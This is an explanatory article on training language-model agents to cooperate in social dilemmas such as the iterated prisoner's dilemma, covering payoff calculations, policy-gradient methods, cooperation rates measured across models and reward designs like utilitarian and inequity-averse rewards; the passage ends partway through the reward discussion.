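# Training language-model agents to cooperate in mixed-motive games: rewards, exploitability, transfer and durability

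## What is a mixed-motive game, and how is a language model trained on one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In some, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, while in others, such as two people carrying a table, everyone has the same aim. A mixed-motive game has elements of both, because the players gain by working together but each can also gain at the others' expense. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does.

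Software can face social dilemmas too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and together knocked some of the sites offline. Each crawler's owner benefited from downloading fast, but no owner benefited when a site went down. Language models increasingly act as agents for different people and companies, so similar conflicts are likely to become more common. Researchers have therefore begun to train these models in small games to find out whether they learn to cooperate and what kind of cooperation they learn.

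### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows the points for each combination of choices, with the row player's points first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
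|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on this exact table. Their study is the running example from here on.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is one point better in both cases, which means that it strictly dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

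A cooperative move lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. In a single round, the player gains nothing in return for it.

### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what happened, so a player can respond to a defection. The simplest way to do so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered this strategy in the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It was the simplest entry in each tournament and won both.

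Whether a player gains by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player depends on how much future rounds count. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. δ can also stand for the probability that another round takes place. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses it in this second sense and calls it the continuation probability.

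Against tit-for-tat, three plans are worth comparing:

- Steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, which adds up to 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Permanent defection earns 4 once and then 1 for ever, because tit-for-tat defects from the second round on: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternation, starting with a defection, earns 4, then 0, then 4, then 0: 4 + 4δ² + 4δ⁴ + … = 4/(1 − δ²).

Steady cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which holds when δ is at least 1/3. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternation when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4/(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this becomes 3(1 + δ) ≥ 4, which also holds when δ is at least 1/3.

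No other plan needs checking, because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move. A player who has just defected can either defect again or cooperate, and at least one best plan makes the same choice after every defection.

The two thresholds agree because both depend on the same trade-off. A cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and, through tit-for-tat, raises it by 3 one round later, which makes up for the loss when 3δ is at least 1. When δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points, alternation about 21 and permanent defection 13. When δ = 0.2, the order reverses, and cooperation is worth 3.75, alternation about 4.17 and defection 4.25.

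The 1/3 threshold depends on the payoffs in this table. Piche and colleagues give 5 points instead of 4 for defecting alone. With that change, cooperation beats permanent defection when δ is above 1/2, but it beats alternation only when δ is above 2/3.

The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by tossing a biased coin after each round to decide whether the game continues. This may matter less in practice for trained models. Piche and colleagues ran games of a fixed ten rounds and report no empirical difference from games of random length.

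Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but not certain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single round, the players can sustain it in equilibrium when the probability of another round is high enough. Their proof uses a strategy harsher than tit-for-tat, in which one departure from the agreed play returns the players to the worse equilibrium, possibly permanently. Always defecting is still an equilibrium too, because neither player gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes reaching the cooperative ones through independent reinforcement learning as a continuing difficulty.

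### Other mixed-motive games

Researchers also use several games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Tennant and colleagues pay each player 4 for hunting the stag together. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, so a player has no reason to defect unless they doubt that the other will cooperate. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the worst result is 0 for both if neither swerves. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if only one does, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Mutual cooperation, where both swerve, therefore does not produce the most points in this version, because the total is 4 rather than the 5 produced when only one swerves.

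A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. The three-player payoffs in *CoopEval* match a game in which each player starts with 1 unit, and all contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one player keeps the unit while the other two contribute, that player ends with 2 and the others end with 1 each.

Negotiation games add offers and sometimes messages. In Trust-and-Split, which Piche and colleagues designed, two agents divide ten coins that are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other. Each agent gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who has the high value. Each agent sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. Claiming all ten coins is the better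 move in any single round, but if both agents do it, they get five coins each and 55 points in total. If they instead report their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to the agent who values them more, they get 100 points in total, and over many rounds each agent has the high value about half the time. Split No-Comm, by the same group, has three kinds of item, values known to both agents, and no messages.

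### How a text model becomes a player

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. This makes it a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores, needs only a policy, so a language model can be trained as a player in a game.

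Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google that is very small by current standards, with about two billion parameters. Their prompt contains the payoff table, both players' moves and points from the previous round, and an instruction to answer "action1" or "action2". It omits the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect" because the model's original training text will have included discussions of this famous game, which the model might repeat. Piche and colleagues label the moves A and B for the same reason.

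A program then reads the move from the model's output. Tennant and colleagues cut the answer at two tokens, the length of each label, and give a reward of −6 for anything that is not one of the two labels. They chose not to block all other output because they thought this might hide undesirable behaviour. In about one in six of their early runs, the model never produced a valid label despite the penalty, and they left those runs out of their analysis.

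The training procedure then assigns the move a number, called the reward. In payoff-only training, the reward is the model's own score in the game. A designer can also base it on something else, such as the sum of both players' points.

The usual way to learn from the reward is a policy-gradient update. The model plays many games, and the update then shifts its parameters so that moves that turned out well become more likely and moves that turned out badly become less likely. For one move *a* in situation *s*, the shift is proportional to

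A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to the move, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability. The return is the sum of rewards from that move onwards, with later rewards discounted by δ as in the calculation above. The advantage, A(s, a), is the return minus the return expected from that situation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the move and a negative one lowers it.

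GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) estimates the expected result from a group of parallel attempts. In Piche and colleagues' version for multi-round games, the model plays a group of complete games from the same random starting conditions, and the advantage in each game is its return minus the average return of the others. Suppose the model plays three games against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, one with each plan above. The returns are 30 for cooperating throughout, about 21 for alternating and 13 for permanently defecting. The opening cooperation in the first game gets an advantage of about +13 and the opening defections in the other two get about −0.4 and −12.5, so the update makes cooperation more likely.

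If the return counts only the current round, the result is the opposite. Defecting against a cooperator scores 4 rather than 3, so the model learns to defect even though its partner will retaliate. This may explain why Tennant and colleagues' payoff-only agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which they call a classic equilibrium. By the calculation above, defection is the best reply to tit-for-tat only when δ is below 1/3. Their published reward formulas give each answer only the points from its own round, which in effect sets δ to zero.

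Tennant and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that they describe as the most common one for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning. PPO limits how far one update can move the model's probabilities. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model's distribution over words, because a model trained only to collect points may lose the ability to write coherent sentences.

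Both groups used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A network stores its parameters in large matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one, and the length of their shorter side is called the rank. With rank 64, Tennant and colleagues trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model has, and one graphics processor was enough. Piche and colleagues' runs with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, took about 6 to 56 hours each on one processor, depending on the game and the opponent. The small amount of computing needed is a large part of why the evidence in this field comes mostly from small open models.

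The learner also needs an opponent. A fixed opponent such as tit-for-tat keeps the task stable. Training two models at the same time makes it unstable, because a move that worked earlier may fail once the other model has changed. In self-play, the model plays against itself, and it can end up playing well against its current version but poorly against older ones. Piche and colleagues therefore store earlier versions and draw the opponent from them in half of the games. This takes little storage with LoRA, since only the small added part of each version needs to be saved. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* instead has each learner play half its games against another learner and half against a simple player defined by five probabilities, which are its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One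 setting of these probabilities gives tit-for-tat, and setting all five to zero gives permanent defection.

### What to measure in a trained agent

A report that training made an agent cooperative can mean three things that are easily confused. The agent may make cooperative moves in the game it trained on, it may avoid being exploited by opponents who do not cooperate, or it may have a cooperative disposition, meaning that it tends to cooperate across games, partners and wordings.

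The simplest thing to count is cooperative moves in the training game. Tennant and colleagues record how often the agent cooperates or defects after each possible last move of its opponent. This detail matters because different strategies can earn the same average score. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points each per round, and so do two players who always cooperate.

An agent's robustness can be seen only by changing its partner. Over ten rounds against a permanent defector, an unconditional cooperator ends with 0 points to the defector's 40, while tit-for-tat loses the first round and ends with 9 points to the defector's 13. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other player is uncooperative. They test this with defectors, some hand-written and some trained, and also by freezing the agent and training a new model only to score as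 high as possible against it. Training a new model is the harder test because a learner can find weaknesses that fixed strategies miss. Passing it still doesn't guarantee robustness, and they state that they offer no worst-case bound.

Testing whether an agent has learned a disposition requires going beyond the training game. Tennant and colleagues tried their agents on four other payoff tables and on a question about whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone. One of the tables gives both players 4 for the move labelled as defection and 1 for the move labelled as cooperation, so an agent that keeps "cooperating" there helps nobody. When they kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the agent trained on its own score looked highly moral, because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation. For their main tests they switched to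 new labels, "action3" and "action4", so that agents could not simply repeat a word they had learned to choose. Tennant and colleagues note that an agent might still match the new pair to the old one by numerical order.

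## How do language models play before cooperative training, and after training on their own score alone?

Judging what cooperative training adds requires knowing how models play without it, which depends heavily on the set-up. The same model can cooperate through most of a ten-round game but defect whenever it plays a single round.

### Single rounds, repeated rounds and moral stories

Early chat models cooperated readily. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues, who found earlier models more forgiving and slower to retaliate than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Newer models are much less generous in single rounds. As the baseline for their own benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues ran five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on four single-round dilemmas:

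- the prisoner's dilemma
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one, except that whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its unit in roughly 80% of cases. The newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B) defected in all four games, usually in 100% of their decisions. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07. GPT-4o scored below zero, at −0.13, because it cooperated when the others did not.

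Every model had instructions to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a single round. So the newer models were following the stated incentives, and their defection doesn't show that they were unable to cooperate. When the same models played one another repeatedly, the average rose to 0.59.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, mostly in games of five to twenty rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to meta-analyses Affonso cites. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) and 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while the rate for Google's Flash models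 rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so model size explains some of OpenAI's apparent decline.

Gemini 3 Flash, which was in both studies, defected in the single-round dilemmas but cooperated in more than half of its moves in the repeated ones. Play in the final round helps to explain this. Affonso's prompt stated that the prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine and never cooperated in round ten. A known last round has the same incentives as a single-round game, so the two results are consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but notes that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the end.

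Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have a reputation for free-riding, or drawing on a common pool without contributing to it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported this for public goods games in 2025. Tewolde and colleagues no longer found that reasoning made the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off and the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B defected too. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on reasoning traces. *Same Method, Different Task*, a position paper by Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) about simulating societies with language models, predicts that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which would mean more defection in some games and more cooperation in others. The jump from 0.07 to 0.59 under repetition fits that prediction, though it came from changing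 the game and not the reasoning.

The story around the payoffs also affects how models play. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, first in neutral wording and then as a moral choice. In one version, the model runs a company that can train its product on data that respects or violates users' privacy. If only one of two rivals violates privacy, it wins 75% of new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

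With neutral wording, the nine models cooperated between 0% and 34% of the time. The moral wording raised the rate in every model, from about 17% to 41% on average, and widened the gap between models, with rates from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In these runs the opponent either always cooperated or always defected, so cooperating could not improve later payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's payoff fell from 68% to 24% of the attainable range. A baseline from a game with neutral labels, which most training studies use, is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will act in a story about customers or pollution.

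### What post-training does to play with a long memory

All the models above are finished products, which developers build in stages. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a network to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then train the base model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a further stage, they optimise it for people's preferences or some other reward. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

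In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each of the three stages. They call the third stage Aligned. The 21 checkpoints played seven games: a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, a three-player donation version of the prisoner's dilemma, a volunteer's dilemma, an assurance game (a group version of the stag hunt), a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The first six offer a choice between a cooperative and an uncooperative action, and the main results average over those six.

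Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. Each copy was told that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should earn the most points in the long run, and it wrote a short rationale before choosing. The prompt listed either the last two rounds or the last forty. Liu and colleagues coined the term "memory curse" in an earlier 2026 paper for a fall in cooperation when agents can see more of the past. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grows from two rounds to forty.

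| Model family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Mean** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

All fourteen post-trained checkpoints cooperated less with the longer history, and in six of the seven families the fall was larger than in the base model. Most of the change came with SFT. The extra fall from SFT to Aligned averaged 2.8 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The estimate for SFT against Base is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly −13.7 to −0.2 points, calculated from the published mean and spread.

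Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. When a model stops cooperating after a defection, its partner sees this in the next round, and if neither readily resumes cooperating, each keeps giving the other a reason to hold back. A defection stays in the prompt for only two rounds with a two-round window, but for up to forty with a forty-round window.

Several base models seem hardly to have used the payoffs in the prompt. In the public goods game with forty visible rounds, the base models of the SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama families contributed in more than 98% of their decisions at every payoff setting. The Mistral base model stayed within one percentage point of 48%, whether a contributed unit returned 0.8 or 0.4 to the contributor. A model that gives much the same answer whatever the prompt contains cannot show a memory curse. Liu and colleagues answer that some base models do respond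 to history, and they point to InternLM2 and the Qwen3 base model of the Nemotron family. But post-training weakened the effect in InternLM2 and strengthened it in the Qwen3 model. Part of the measured amplification may therefore come from post-training making models respond to the game at all.

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer gives up some payoff and everyone benefits, Aligned checkpoints volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than SFT checkpoints in a one-shot decision but about 7 points less often in repeated play. The shift went the same way in all seven model families. Testing only one-shot decisions would therefore have ranked the two stages wrongly.

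For the other test, the group held the record of past rounds fixed and changed only the prompt's statement about the future: either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. In theory this should matter a great deal, because future rounds give players a reason to cooperate. The prospect of another round raised restraint in the common-pool game by 15 points, but it changed cooperation by only 3 points in the donation game and by less than 1 in the public goods game. Even in a stated last round, when past records don't affect which choice gives the higher payoff, they lowered public-goods contributions by about 16 points at SFT and 12 at Aligned. Results varied widely between model families, but on average these small models responded more to their partners' past behavior than to the prospect of future rounds.

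### Does the cooperation come from pretraining or post-training?

Downes and colleagues dispute the usual explanation that chat models over-cooperate because their developers trained them to be helpful. They rely on work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), who found a stronger cooperative tendency in the base version of Llama-3-8B than in the instruction-tuned version. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence covers one pair of models and one game.

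CoopShift found that, with forty visible rounds, base models cooperated more on average than the SFT or Aligned models in all six games. The gap was widest in the donation game, at about 54% for Base, 14% for SFT and 10% for Aligned. But some model families cooperated more after post-training. At the most favourable payoff in the public goods game, contributions in the Nemotron family rose from 17% at Base to 64% after SFT, and in the Zephyr family from 48% at Base to 91% at the Aligned stage. Post-training lowered contributions mostly in families whose base model had almost always contributed.

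Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, and attributes the differences to the developers' training pipelines. All the models did about equally well in games of pure coordination, which Affonso attributes to what they all learned in pretraining. But developers choose the pretraining data as well as the post-training, so a comparison between companies can't separate the effects of the two.

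The results are compatible if pretraining on human text makes many models cooperate by default, while post-training makes them respond to payoffs and instructions, with a level of cooperation that depends on what the developer rewarded. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron family through seven stages. A later round of reinforcement learning on instruction-following raised cooperation again, but the larger fall with long histories remained.

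Downes and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text has never had anything at stake. In their experiment, agents had to withdraw at least 13.75 units per period from a shared stock to stay solvent, and 13 of 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents went bankrupt because they withdrew too little. The experiment cannot settle the question because, as Downes and colleagues point out, one agent's withdrawals never affected another's payoff. They propose using mixed-motive settings to shape agents as well as test them. Training agents on their own payoff alone is the most direct way to do that.

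### Three games for training

Piche and colleagues built a testbed of three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting while the other player cooperates earns 5 points instead of 4 and the other payoffs remain 3, 1 and 0.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls each round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each agent, depending on its type. The agents value at least one type differently, but the values add up to the same total for both. Both agents know all the values but cannot talk, and they propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If they claim more than ten of a type in total, the game divides those items by the same proportional rule as in Trust-and-Split.

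Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls 10 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they split the balls evenly, each gets 150 points. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, worth 105 points. If only Alice claims everything, she gets about 172 points and Bob about 83. Claiming everything is again the best move in a single round, whatever the other agent does.

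In Trust-and-Split, the coin game with private hands, the agents also talk to each other. They take turns speaking first, and either may lie about its hand. Both see the hands and the claims before the next round, so an agent can discover a lie and respond to it.

The table shows the points per agent per round when both agents cooperate fully and when both are greedy. The last column gives the average for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in a run without one component of the method. In that run, the model trained on its own score and still used the store of older opponents.

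| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | After payoff-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 29.0 |

In their main experiment, Piche and colleagues used plain self-play to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own payoffs alone. Average rewards fell or settled to the greedy level in every game. All three random seeds of the ablation also ended in greedy play.

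The path to greedy play varied by game and model. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy average and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models played badly at first and then went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents claimed the maximum of every item, including the ones they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

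Researchers had seen small networks learn to defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma as early as 1996. Piche and colleagues found that the habits a language model learns from human text do not prevent this, at least in open models of up to about eight billion parameters playing two-player games.

### Why the gradient leads to greed

Consider first two players who ignore the past. The learner cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*. With the payoffs above, the learner's expected score in a round is

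3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of the learner's expected score with respect to *p* is −(1 + q). This is negative for every value of *q*, so the update always lowers *p*, the probability of cooperating. The push towards defection is strongest when the partner always cooperates, where the slope is −2. The two players' combined score has a slope of 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so lowering *p* raises the learner's score but reduces the combined score.

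Cooperation can become the better choice when the partner remembers the learner's moves. Let *r* be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. For tit-for-tat, *r* is 1, and for a partner that ignores the learner's moves, it is 0. Suppose that the partner responds only to the last move and that the learner will cooperate in the next round regardless. Cooperating now then lowers the learner's expected score by 1 + *q* in this round, where *q* is the probability that the partner cooperates, and raises it by 3*r* in the next. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used for this game, and a partner that almost always cooperates, cooperating raises the learner's total expected score only if 2.7*r* is greater than 2, so *r* must exceed about 0.74. An untrained model that forgives as easily as the early chat models did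 falls well short of that, so the learner can defect without losing much.

In self-play, both sides learn to defect together. As defection spreads, an occasional cooperative move meets a defecting partner and earns 0 where defecting would have earned 1, and the partner is unlikely to cooperate in return. The move's advantage is negative, so the next update makes cooperation even rarer. The learners then have almost no examples of successful cooperation to learn from.

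The other part of the explanation is that payoff-only training ignores the partner's learning. The learner's expected return depends on its own parameters, θ₁, and its partner's, θ₂. Each update moves θ₁ in the direction that raises the learner's return while treating θ₂ as a fixed part of the environment. But the partner's next update depends on how the learner has just played. A learner that rewards cooperation and punishes defection teaches its partner to cooperate, and it would benefit from that later. The gradient does not include this later benefit.

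Opponent shaping restores the missing credit. LOLA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues, explicitly models the partner's learning step, and small networks trained with it learned tit-for-tat. The compute it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used for language models. Piche and colleagues use Advantage Alignment, an approximation that needs less compute. The ablation in the table removes only the Advantage Alignment term and keeps the same games, the same ten rounds and the same store of older opponents. Agents averaged 2.96 points in the prisoner's dilemma with the term and 1.0 without it. The missing credit is therefore a better explanation for the collapse than the fixed game length.

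Selecting among already trained models can also reduce cooperation, without further training. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that scored better in the single-round dilemmas became more common. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, disappeared from the population, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 on the scale where universal defection is 0.

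## What can a reward pay for, if the aim is cooperation?

Piche and colleagues' models learned to play greedily when trained on the player's own score, so the obvious remedy is to change the score. The training program can add a bonus to a player's points, subtract a penalty, or replace the points altogether before it updates the model.

The reward can change while the game described to the model stays the same. Tennant and colleagues showed their model the original payoff table whatever the reward, and asked what it would do to get "the highest possible score in points". A model rewarded for cooperating therefore learns to give an answer that is wrong if the question is taken literally. It may come to count the other player's points as part of the score, or it may only learn which label to print. Both earn the same reward, so only tests outside the training game can tell them apart.

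### Origins in small networks

Researchers worked out most of these rewards before they had language models to train. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, simulated worlds where cooperating takes a series of actions instead of a single move. Networks trained there only on their own points tended to exhaust shared resources. Over the next three years, several groups changed the reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer rewarded each agent partly for its partner's points, Hughes and colleagues penalised unequal outcomes, and McKee and colleagues penalised departures from a target balance between an agent's own points and those of others. Another method from this period rewarded agents for causally influencing what others did.

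This line of work continues alongside research on language models. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, combines altruism and fairness in a single reward-sharing scheme. The networks in this line of work start from random parameters, so any cooperation has to come from the reward. A language model has already learned habits from human text, and the same reward may strengthen or work against them.

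### The running game under each reward

Any of these rewards turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game for the learner. The table shows the learner's reward for each outcome of one round, with Tennant and colleagues' original payoffs in the first row. The letters are weights that the designer chooses.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only learner cooperates | Only learner defects | Both defect |
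|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of both players' points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mix with weight w on the partner | 3 | 4w | 4 − 4w | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | −4α | 4 − 4β | 1 |
| Geometric mean of both players' points | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule penalty alone, after the partner cooperated | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Own points and rule penalty, after the partner cooperated | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
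| *Homo moralis* with weight κ | 3 | 3κ | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

In each row, cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator if "both cooperate" is worth more than "only learner defects", and the better reply to a defector if "only learner cooperates" is worth more than "both defect".

### Counting the partner's points

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. A cooperative move takes 1 point from the learner and gives the partner 3, so it raises the sum by 2 whatever the partner does. Cooperation therefore strictly dominates under this reward, and the learner no longer faces a dilemma.

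A designer can also count the partner's points only in part:

reward = (1 − w) · own points + w · partner's points

Cooperating changes this reward by −(1 − w) + 3w, or 4w − 1, which is positive when w is above 1/4. At w = 1/2 the reward is half the utilitarian sum. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the reward as (1 − α) times a player's own points plus α times the total. Since the total includes the player's own points, this equals own points plus α times the partner's, and cooperating raises it when α is above 1/3. At both thresholds the partner's points count one third as much as the player's own, so a weight is hard to interpret without its formula.

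The threshold is lower when the learner takes future rounds into account. Against tit-for-tat, a cooperative move also brings a cooperative reply one round later, from which the learner gains 3 points and the partner loses 1. The condition for cooperating becomes 4w − 1 + δ(3 − 4w) > 0. With δ = 0.2, a selfish player does better by defecting against tit-for-tat, but a weight just above 1/8 is enough to make cooperating better. Tennant and colleagues' rewards in effect set δ to zero, so the single-round thresholds apply to them.

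The threshold also depends on the payoff table. If defecting alone earns 5 points, as in the version that Piche and colleagues used, cooperation is the better reply to a defector when w is above 1/5, but the better reply to a cooperator only when w is above 2/5. At w = 0.3 the learner does best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. The same weight makes cooperation dominant in the 4-point table, so a designer who chose it for that table would create an incentive to exploit cooperators by using it with the 5-point table.

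The utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, can also fail to favour cooperation. In Tennant and colleagues' version of chicken, the sum is highest when only one player swerves, so it rewards driving straight at a partner who swerves. If an agent trains only on the prisoner's dilemma, "raise the total" and "always cooperate" earn the same reward, so the agent gets no evidence of the difference.

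Xu and colleagues object that the sum is unfair because it doesn't reflect who makes the sacrifice. A split of 4 and 0 counts the same as a split of 2 and 2. Their example is a healthy person who, on a strict utilitarian calculation, ought to give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

To calculate the sum or the mix, the training program needs the partner's points. This is easy in a matrix game, where the same program scores both players. In a negotiation between two companies, it would be much harder to get the "reliable estimate" that Tennant and colleagues require. Both players' points must also be in the same unit. If one player's payoffs are in dollars and the other's in cents, adding them gives the second player's payoffs a hundred times the weight.

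### Penalising unequal outcomes

Inequity aversion leaves the learner's own points in place and subtracts something whenever the two players' results differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the formula, which for two players is

reward = own − α · max(partner − own, 0) − β · max(own − partner, 0)

α weights the penalty for being behind, and β weights the penalty for being ahead. In longer games, the penalty terms use running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, because two agents may do equally well but collect points at different times.

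In the running game, exploiting a cooperator puts the learner 4 points ahead, so its reward is 4 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3 and becomes stable once β is above 1/4. Against a defector, however, cooperating gives −4α and defecting gives 1. Cooperation is therefore the worse reply for every non-negative α, and a larger α makes it worse still. Mutual defection also gives both players equal outcomes, so it is not penalized and stays stable.

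The partner's behaviour therefore decides which way training pushes. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, the learner does better by cooperating when *q* is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β). With β = 0.5, this threshold is one half when α = 0 and three quarters when α = 0.5. In neutral wording, the nine models that Backmann and colleagues tested cooperated at most 34% of the time. Two such models training together would start below the threshold under either setting, and the reward would push both towards defection. Adding α makes defection harder to escape, even though it may look like the other half of fairness.

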